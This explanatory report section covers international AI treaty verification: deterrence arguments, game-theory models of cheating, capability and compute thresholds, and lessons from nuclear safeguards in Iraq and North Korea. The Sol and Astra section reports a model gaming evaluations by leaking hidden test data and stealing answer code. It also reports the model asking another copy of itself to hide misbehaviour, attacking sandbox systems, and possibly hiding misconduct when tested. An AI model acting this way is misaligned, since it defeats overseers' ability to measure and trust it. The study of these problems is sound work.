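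In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divided the argument for MAIM into three steps and gave each a probability. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thought it 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months. If both were true, he thought it 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM describes what will happen.

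The figures are Delaney's own judgement, and he treats the steps as largely independent even though he notes that China's willingness to attack depends on how it expects Washington to respond. He also does not calculate the chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States refuses to back down. If the United States refuses in the remaining 40 per cent of cases, that chance is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent, which makes this dangerous outcome two-thirds as likely as success.

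### Why punishment weakens near the finish

*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (RAND, 2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, uses game theory to model a less violent arrangement, in which two rivals agree to hold back from AGI and punish cheating. The model has two stages. First, each state chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. Oversight matters because a government that can't see what its companies are doing can't prove to anyone else that it is keeping an agreement.

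In the second stage, the states face each other repeatedly until AGI arrives, and neither can directly observe whether the other complies. In each period, a state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a catastrophe deters some cheating, since the cheater would suffer too. But a state that cheats to reach AGI first is deterred only if it expects its rival to find out and punish it.

This deterrent weakens as AGI gets closer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a cheater gains 12 points by cheating now, but that a rival who discovers it ends their cooperation, and the cheater then loses 3 points in each period until AGI arrives. Suppose also that inspectors discover cheating 60 per cent of the time. With ten periods left, the expected punishment is 0.6 × 3 × 10 = 18 points, which is more than the gain. With two periods left, it is 0.6 × 3 × 2 = 3.6 points,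 which is much less than the gain. Even if inspectors always discovered cheating, the punishment with two periods left would be only 6 points. Leaders act on how much time they think is left, so a false rumour that AGI is close could weaken the deterrent as much as AGI actually being close.

Sytsma and Moon conclude that near the end, only penalties that apply after AGI arrives may still deter cheating. If a cheater in the example would also lose a share of later benefits worth 20 points, the expected punishment with two periods left would be 0.6 × 26 = 15.6, enough to make cheating a bad bet again. They advise states to create such arrangements early, while ordinary punishments can still back them up. But the winner might by then be strong enough to ignore the penalty.

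Supporters of force could instead argue that sanctions and a return to racing work too slowly when a training run is nearly finished, while a missile or cyberattack only has to arrive before the run ends. The argument for a first-strike clause is therefore strongest when governments have the least time to check whether an alarm is false.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason why restraint becomes harder over time. It models two countries that pause AI development but keep installing chips, with compute doubling every six months. A country that secretly resumes work therefore advances faster the longer the pause has lasted. A country that begins six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it resumed after a year of compliance, and 5.74 months if it resumed after two years.

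The leader has to discover the breach within that window. If monitoring detects a breach at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of discovery within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With Gan's assumed payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable, and each country would pay for a rate of up to about 0.056 per month. That budget would be enough for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and his result assumes that being overtaken even temporarily is a decisive loss.

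A 32 per cent chance of discovery would hardly satisfy a government that regards the forbidden run as a first strike, because about two breaches in three would succeed. By the same formula, reducing that share to one in twenty at the start of the pause requires a detection rate of 0.25 per month, about four and a half times what either country in the model is willing to pay for.

### What inspections would change

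A treaty with inspections would answer much of Arnold's objection. Inspectors who can count chips and check what the chips are computing don't have to guess at a rival's progress from satellite images and stolen messages, and a wrongly suspected government can invite them in. But they could still miss an undeclared data centre, and counting chips would not reveal a better algorithm.

A compute threshold also gives both sides a line they can state in advance. If the parties grant access before anyone suspects a breach, nobody has to threaten an attack to get it, which removes the circularity Abecassis found. He favours earlier lines, drawn at chip production or at the concentration of chips in data centres, but any of these lines is only a proxy for danger.

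Inspections would do less to reduce the dangers of using force. A confirmed violation would make an attack easier to justify, but a nuclear-armed host could still retaliate. Good inspections might make sabotage more effective, because attackers could use a register of every large cluster as a list of targets. A government that feared attack would have a reason to leave sites off the register. If it followed Mazarr's advice to conceal and disperse its data centres, it would hinder inspectors as well as attackers.

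The first of Delaney's three premises would matter less under a treaty, because a state that didn't expect another country to dominate it might join out of fear of losing control of AI. But a treaty that relied on force would still depend on whether anyone would carry out an attack and whether the violator would then back down.

The problem of the last few periods would also remain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for checking compliance almost continuously, so that a cheater would have perhaps a few hours to gain a decisive advantage before its rival responded. That would make most early cheating pointless. Near the finish, however, accurate information can increase the danger. In the game analysed in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush its own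 unsafe system into use. The paper suggests combining verification with an agreement to share the winnings.

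## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: judging whether a model crossed a capability threshold

Governments that fear superintelligence fear what a model could do, so a treaty would ideally define its limit by capability. Someone would then have to test each suspect model and decide whether it had crossed that limit. Two models that OpenAI released in 2026 show how hard that decision can be. OpenAI ran many of the tests itself and gave outsiders access to run others, which is more help than an inspector could expect from a government suspected of cheating.

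### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, expresses their ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task on which a model should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The horizon measures difficulty, not the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the expert's. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to attempt most of them so that it knows how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

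In a report dated 26 June, METR (2026) said it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about METR's secret tests. In another task, it extracted concealed source code that set out the expected answer.

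METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts raises the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out.

An example with invented numbers shows why the scoring matters. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 38 per cent of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 75 per cent and the horizon is longer. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the rate is 60 per cent, but it is based on only five attempts. Sol cheated on several of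 the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and there were few of those tasks. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it does not regard any of the three figures for Sol as robust.

A treaty might prohibit models with a horizon above 40 hours. Sol would be below that limit on METR's usual scoring, although the interval reaches it, and well above it on either of the other scorings. A government that wanted to clear the model could argue that stealing the answer to a programming task shows no skill at programming, while one that wanted to condemn it could reply that breaking into a test environment is itself a dangerous skill. Both would have a point, and the treaty would have to specify which scoring counts before anyone ran the test.

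METR judged that, as of 26 June, Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached the level that OpenAI calls Critical for AI self-improvement. It based this mostly on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it, because the time horizon was inconclusive. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before it was published. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under a treaty, a rival government would be unlikely to accept a finding that the accused developer could have blocked.

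### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few moves, and people can solve all of the games. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

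The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, depending on its reasoning setting, and 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when that setting was "none". The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

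ARC Prize reports both figures, using the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the adapter to see what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI based on either. News coverage was less careful. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch story compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

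Puzzle games don't measure danger, but any benchmark written into a treaty could have this problem. If the threshold were 90 per cent, an inspector using neutral software would clear Astra, while one using OpenAI's features would find a violation. The higher score is probably the better guide to risk, because it shows what the model can do when someone uses it well. But a better harness could then turn a lawful model into a prohibited one without any further training. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a jump in Sol's score with no change to its weights.

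The judgment would also depend heavily on which ability the treaty named. *AI software progress*, an index page from the research group Epoch AI, ranks Astra first overall and in mathematics but not in software engineering.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

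On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" this level, citing tests from the previous few days and the views of experts. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company believed Astra did meet it. Two days later OpenAI released the model with restrictions on advanced cyber work, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was its first model at this level.

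The published evidence is fairly strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than Sol on these and also found and used two unreported flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. On a well-protected operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. These examples don't show how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

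On 6 August, OpenAI's staff could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September they were convinced it had. Astra presumably had the ability before either date, since OpenAI attributes its changed assessment to further testing and not to a change in the model. The choice between these dates would have mattered under a treaty that stopped further training once a model reached that level, because on 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra that it had paused for safety reasons. The restart would have violated a ban triggered by doubt, but a ban that required a positive finding would have allowed the run to continue for four days. All of these assessments came from OpenAI, so other governments learned of the problem only because the company chose to publish it.

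### Testing comes too late to stop a run

METR, ARC Prize and OpenAI all tested a model that already existed, but a first-strike clause is meant to stop a dangerous model from being trained. MIRI's draft treaty limits compute rather than capabilities because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do.

Inspectors could test checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training. But a METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. In a five-week run, the result for a checkpoint from the end of the third week would arrive in the fourth or fifth, when the model had already improved. And if the checkpoint had crossed the threshold, the dangerous model would already exist. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that this is much worse than a run in progress because a model may need 10,000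 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A state that deleted its copies could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted them all, so the rivals would have to monitor even small clusters for signs that someone was using the model.

Governments might instead look for early warning in published test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. Under realistic conditions, their method detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. On real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times faster from April 2024, just under the twofold increase needed to trigger an alarm. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, in combination with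 other evidence.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI later set traps for Sol and Astra by giving them very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better behaved. It may be, but METR had warned in June that if future models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders cannot rule this out by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

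A high score on a capability test is better evidence than a low one. A model that produces a working attack on a browser has that ability, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may be deliberately underperforming. An inspector could therefore use such tests to establish a violation but never to clear a state completely.

### How better methods weaken a compute limit

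Counting operations avoids most of these problems, because the total doesn't depend on the harness or the model's behavior. The parties still need to define how to count them. The draft treaty counts operations either as performed or converted to 16-bit arithmetic, whichever total is higher, so that a developer can't halve the count by using 8-bit numbers.

But developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so each year they need less compute to reach the same level. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of *C* FLOP matches a run of *C* × *g*ᵗ FLOP with today's methods. If *g* is 3, a lawful run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after three years, match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, since 3³ = 27. If *g* is 6, it would match 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

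| Improvement per year | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches after three years | Limit needed by then to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

If progress ran at 6 times a year, the parties would have to lower the ban to a level at which the draft now lets anyone train without permission. The cluster size exempt from monitoring, now 16 H100s, would also have to shrink. Even at 3 times a year, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, to less than one chip, and inspectors would be tracking single chips. Barnett thinks that if progress continued until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

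Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues use 3× per year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× from a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues used families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes to estimate how much extra compute improves ability, then attributed the remaining gains over time to better methods. Their central estimate is 6× per year, but one family alone gives 4× and another gives 20×, and the full range runs from 1× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that used the least training compute to match each level of ability others had already reached. This catch-up rate is perhaps the most relevant for a treaty, since a cheater with a small hidden cluster would probably be trying to reproduce what a bigger laboratory had done.

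In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the benchmark study, gives a best guess of 10 times a year and is 80 per cent confident that the rate is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess could easily change. Companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks go out of date quickly, and the published estimates largely miss improvements in the later stages of training.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gains from better methods between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If so, a cap on compute would also slow these gains, which favours the treaty. At 10²³ FLOP, the analysis implies an improvement of only 2.23 times a year. But the experiments stopped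 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this figure is an extrapolation across a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute.

Better data, by contrast, can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability for 3 per cent of the training compute. The draft treaty would leave today's large models in use, so a developer could try to distil them within the limit.

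Some recent progress has hardly needed larger training runs. Epoch AI's analysts think OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Yet on Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about a year of progress at the frontier. A rule based only on training compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Models also do better when they reason for longer on each problem, but a limit on training compute doesn't cover this computation, which happens after training. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of it might still need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

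The draft treaty tries to keep the limit from weakening by banning research into more capable general AI. If a ban cut the yearly improvement in algorithms from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, a lawful run would become about 3.4 times as powerful after three years, instead of 27 times. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, since the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to interview. A ban would still be much harder to verify than a count of chips, because a new algorithm needs no building or power supply. It would also become much less effective once AI systems could do the research.

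### Why a compute limit should trigger an inspection

The number of operations in a training run is poor evidence of danger. Dozens of models exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and after a few years of better methods, a dangerous model might need less than that. A government that attacked as soon as a run exceeded that threshold would probably destroy something harmless, and it might ignore a smaller, dangerous run.

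An inspection at the same line would do much less harm than an attack if the suspicion were wrong, so the parties could set the line low and lower it further as methods improved. If crossing it justified an attack, each reduction would expose more ordinary developers to force. The line would also apply early, since the developer knows the size of the run before it begins. Inspectors could then ask for checkpoints, test them with the developer's own harness, read the model's unedited reasoning, and apply a rule for scoring cheating that all sides had agreed in advance. The draft already provides for tests of models trained with permission below 10²⁴ FLOP. The inspectorate could use the results to track how fast methods were improving and decide when to change the limit.

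Supporters of a first-strike clause can object that the model keeps improving while the inspectors work. A temporary halt would prevent this if the developer obeyed it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, roughly the time METR needs for an evaluation, and then resumed. Halting a run by mistake would delay a company and lose it money, which is far less serious than the war a mistaken strike could start. If the host government refused both the inspection and the halt, its rivals still wouldn't know that the model was dangerous, but they would have a much better reason for sanctions than if they had only an operation count.

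## Nuclear material accounting in Iraq and North Korea, and why chips and weights are harder to count

Inspectors under an AI treaty would keep a register of chips and compare it with what they found on site to see whether any were missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the United Nations, has accounted for plutonium and uranium this way for decades. Its inspections, called safeguards, check that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) not to build any.

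Those countries have to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, but the United States and China do not. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three other nuclear powers, they accept IAEA inspections only at selected facilities, and their agreements let them withdraw material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The two countries that matter most to an AI treaty have therefore never let the IAEA count all their nuclear material.

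### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the variety of the atom that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise this share to around 4 per cent for power stations, and uranium with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically from the used fuel.

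The IAEA sets goals for how much missing material its inspectors should notice and how soon. The amount, called a significant quantity, is roughly what a country might need for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The time depends on how long a well-prepared state would take to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The amounts and manufacturing times below come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, and the time goals come from the 2001 edition.

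| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Time goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | one month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as oxide or another compound | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks | one month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 months | three months |
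| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | one year |

A state that already had the metal could finish the parts about three weeks before the IAEA's deadline, so inspectors could meet it and still be too late. Critics also think the IAEA's threshold amounts are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kg.

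A state first declares what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it, and how each plant is designed. The plant's operator then measures whatever enters and leaves, and usually stops once a year to measure everything inside. Inspectors audit the records and repeat some of the measurements. They weigh containers, measure the radiation coming through their walls, and send small samples to a laboratory. They can't check every container, so they check enough to have a set chance of catching a diversion, which is 90 per cent for the IAEA's stricter checks and 20 per cent for its lighter ones.

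Between visits, the inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a tank, and a camera over a pool of used fuel records anything that leaves it. But Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) point out in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps to watch this way.

Inspectors also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloths. A laboratory can find specks of uranium or plutonium too small to see and measure their isotopes, which are varieties of the same element. The mix of isotopes shows, for example, whether anyone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. Removing every trace from a building is very hard.

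### How measurement error can hide a bomb's worth of plutonium

Inspectors bring the measurements together in a material balance, which works like stocktaking in a warehouse. The IAEA calls any difference "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg in used fuel and ships out 7,400 kg. That should leave 600 kg, but the operator finds only 592 kg, a shortfall of 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

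The IAEA expects a typical error of about 1 per cent in the material balance of a plutonium reprocessing plant, which here is 75 kg. A plant this size could easily come out 8 kg short, or 8 kg over, even if nobody had taken any plutonium.

If the IAEA wants false alarms in no more than 5 per cent of years when no material is taken, it has to ignore any shortfall below about 123 kg, or 1.645 times the typical error. At that threshold, a state that took 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent. It would have to take about 247 kg, enough for 30 bombs, before the chance reached 95 per cent. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites almost the same figure, 246 kg, which Marvin Miller of MIT calculated in 1990 for a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan.

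More frequent balances help because less plutonium passes through the plant between them. The plant in the example would handle about 144 kg in a week, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 5 kg. But a full stocktaking takes about a week, so for weekly balances the operator would have to estimate what was in the pipes while the plant kept running. A government could also take 150 grams a week, well within the weekly error, and have nearly 8 kg after a year.

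Real plants have had shortfalls much larger than one significant quantity. At a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and measure what was inside, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kg. Most of the missing plutonium was apparently powder stuck to the machinery, but a rule that treated eight bombs' worth of missing plutonium as the start of an attack would still have been triggered.

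At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed the growing loss for eight months. The liquid stayed inside the plant, but staff might have been just as slow to notice if someone had been removing it.

A lower alarm threshold would catch more real losses but also produce more false alarms. Kuperman and colleagues write that if inspectors report every suspicious shortfall, many of the reports will be wrong, but if they wait until they are sure, they will miss the deadline. Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to ignore the detection system or switch it off.

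### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the inspectors had no hard information about it.

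After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights. Iraq's first declaration, in April, covered only nuclear material already under safeguards, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An inspection team then traced equipment that used magnets to enrich uranium to military camps, where guards turned the inspectors away. While the team waited at the front gate of one camp, a convoy tried to leave by the back. Inspectors photographed it, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

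The IAEA eventually found thirty sites of nuclear activity in Iraq, which had declared only Tuwaitha, according to the Washington Institute. Iraq had expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s. But it still faced significant hurdles to completing a first bomb, according to IAEA conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

The declared material was where Iraq had said it was, so the accounting had worked as designed. But the inspectors were looking at the wrong part of the site and hardly anywhere else in the country. A later article published by the IAEA calls this a mistake by the whole community, which had built a system that could not detect undeclared work.

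Even Iraq's declared material was less secure than it appeared. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* recounts that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a weapon from safeguarded highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state needs at most three months to convert such uranium for use in a weapon, even from used fuel. Inspectors who came every six months could have arrived after the conversion was finished.

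In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept. Those that do must tell the IAEA about more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and let inspectors visit places where they have declared no nuclear material.

The protocol makes a secret programme riskier but can't rule one out. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded the protocol would not guarantee that all undeclared activities are discovered. When the IAEA concludes that a country has nothing hidden, it can reduce its checks at some declared plants. Kuperman and colleagues object that reducing checks requires great confidence that there is no secret plant in that country or in a second country that might process the material.

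An AI treaty that only checked declared data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. MIRI's draft addresses this by allowing challenge inspections, but the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory.

### North Korea in 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month, North Korea reported separating a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the separation plant.

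Chemists can use such samples to estimate when plutonium was separated, because some of it slowly decays into americium afterward. The mix of isotopes also reflects how long the fuel spent in the reactor. By July 1992, the IAEA had found that North Korea's account didn't fit the evidence. The samples indicated that plutonium had been separated in several operations instead of one. In a briefing to the Security Council that the IAEA (1993) published, its director-general, Hans Blix, compared the waste and the plutonium to "two gloves which don't match". There had to be more of both somewhere.

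The samples showed that the declaration was false but not by how much. Blix said the analysis could not establish whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. A few grams would be useless for a weapon, but 8 kg might be enough for one.

More waste samples could have narrowed this down. A few kilograms of plutonium is no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Eight kilograms would produce 1,600 cubic metres, about two-thirds of an Olympic swimming pool. In September 1992, two IAEA officials visited what seemed to be a one-storey building near the plant. Satellite images, which a United Nations account says came from the United States, showed that it also had a lower floor hidden by landscaping. Another site, which looked like a waste store, had been covered with earth and planted with trees, and its road had been removed.

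North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place. It said both were military sites and complained that the IAEA was using intelligence from another country. The IAEA replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the images. An inspectorate that relied on American intelligence about China, or Chinese intelligence about the United States, would face the same complaint and need its own evidence to answer it.

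On 9 February 1993, the IAEA requested a special inspection in North Korea, its first such request at an undeclared site. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The referral came nearly nine months after the first inconsistencies appeared, while the IAEA's goal was to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within one month.

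The IAEA's board found that North Korea had broken its obligations and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. It did not find that North Korea had a bomb. Governments still had to decide whether to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack, without knowing whether North Korea had enough plutonium for even one weapon. Inspections stopped for a time after September 1993, and the IAEA reported in December that its safeguards had deteriorated further. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the site, then agreed to supply fuel oil and help provide two reactors in return for a freeze. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

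An AI inspectorate could easily end up in the same position if electricity records showed that a data centre had done far more computing than its owner declared. MIRI's draft might allow a government to attack on that evidence, and the government could be mistaken about the danger even if the declaration was false.

### Fissile material, chips and weights compared

Fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, is in most respects easier to track than the chips and model weights an AI treaty would have to control.

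| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | A few dozen plants can produce it | A few factories make the best ones, but millions are in use | Anyone who has a copy can make more |
| Physical signature | Radiation, distinctive isotopes and bulky waste | Electricity use and heat, only while running | None apart from the device that stores them |
| Effect of use | Destroys or changes it | Ordinary wear | None |
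| Lawful uses | Reactor fuel and research | Almost any kind of AI or scientific computing | Almost any kind of software |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires a chip factory | Takes minutes |

Bomb material is rare because hardly any of it occurs in nature. Kuperman and colleagues counted about 25 enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium-fuel plants in operation worldwide. AI chips are commercial goods, and companies have bought them for years without telling any inspector where they are. The first count under a treaty would therefore resemble the one in North Korea, where inspectors had to check the government's account of what it had already produced.

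But inspectors checking that account would have less physical evidence than they had in North Korea. Running a chip produces heat but leaves no chemical waste that they could sample years later. The electricity company may have records, but a government that wanted to hide a training run could alter them.

Using nuclear material also changes it. Fuel that has been in a reactor is intensely radioactive and contains a different mix of isotopes, which is how inspectors caught North Korea. A chip looks the same after five weeks on a prohibited run as it does after five weeks of weather forecasting. Its software may have kept a log, but the owner controls the software.

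Because chips have so many lawful uses, inspectors have to check what they are used for as well as whether any are missing. A material balance detects removal, and plutonium that stays in its sealed container can't become a bomb. But chips can do prohibited training without leaving the building where inspectors counted them, so a state could break the treaty even if its chip register were accurate. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem when a state puts undeclared uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules as a separate task from checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

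This kind of accounting does not work at all for model weights, because they can be stolen over a network. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could send the 2-terabyte file of a trillion-parameter model in about 27 minutes. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 4 first, which usually reduces the model's quality somewhat, would shrink the file to 500 gigabytes and the transfer time to less than seven minutes.

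Someone who stole a model's weights by copying them would leave the original in place. Inspectors drawing up a material balance would count one copy before the theft and one after it, and conclude that nothing was missing. The stolen model would also be ready to run, whereas a state needs weeks or months to turn nuclear material into bomb parts. A safeguard for weights has to prevent copying, because counting them can't reveal it.

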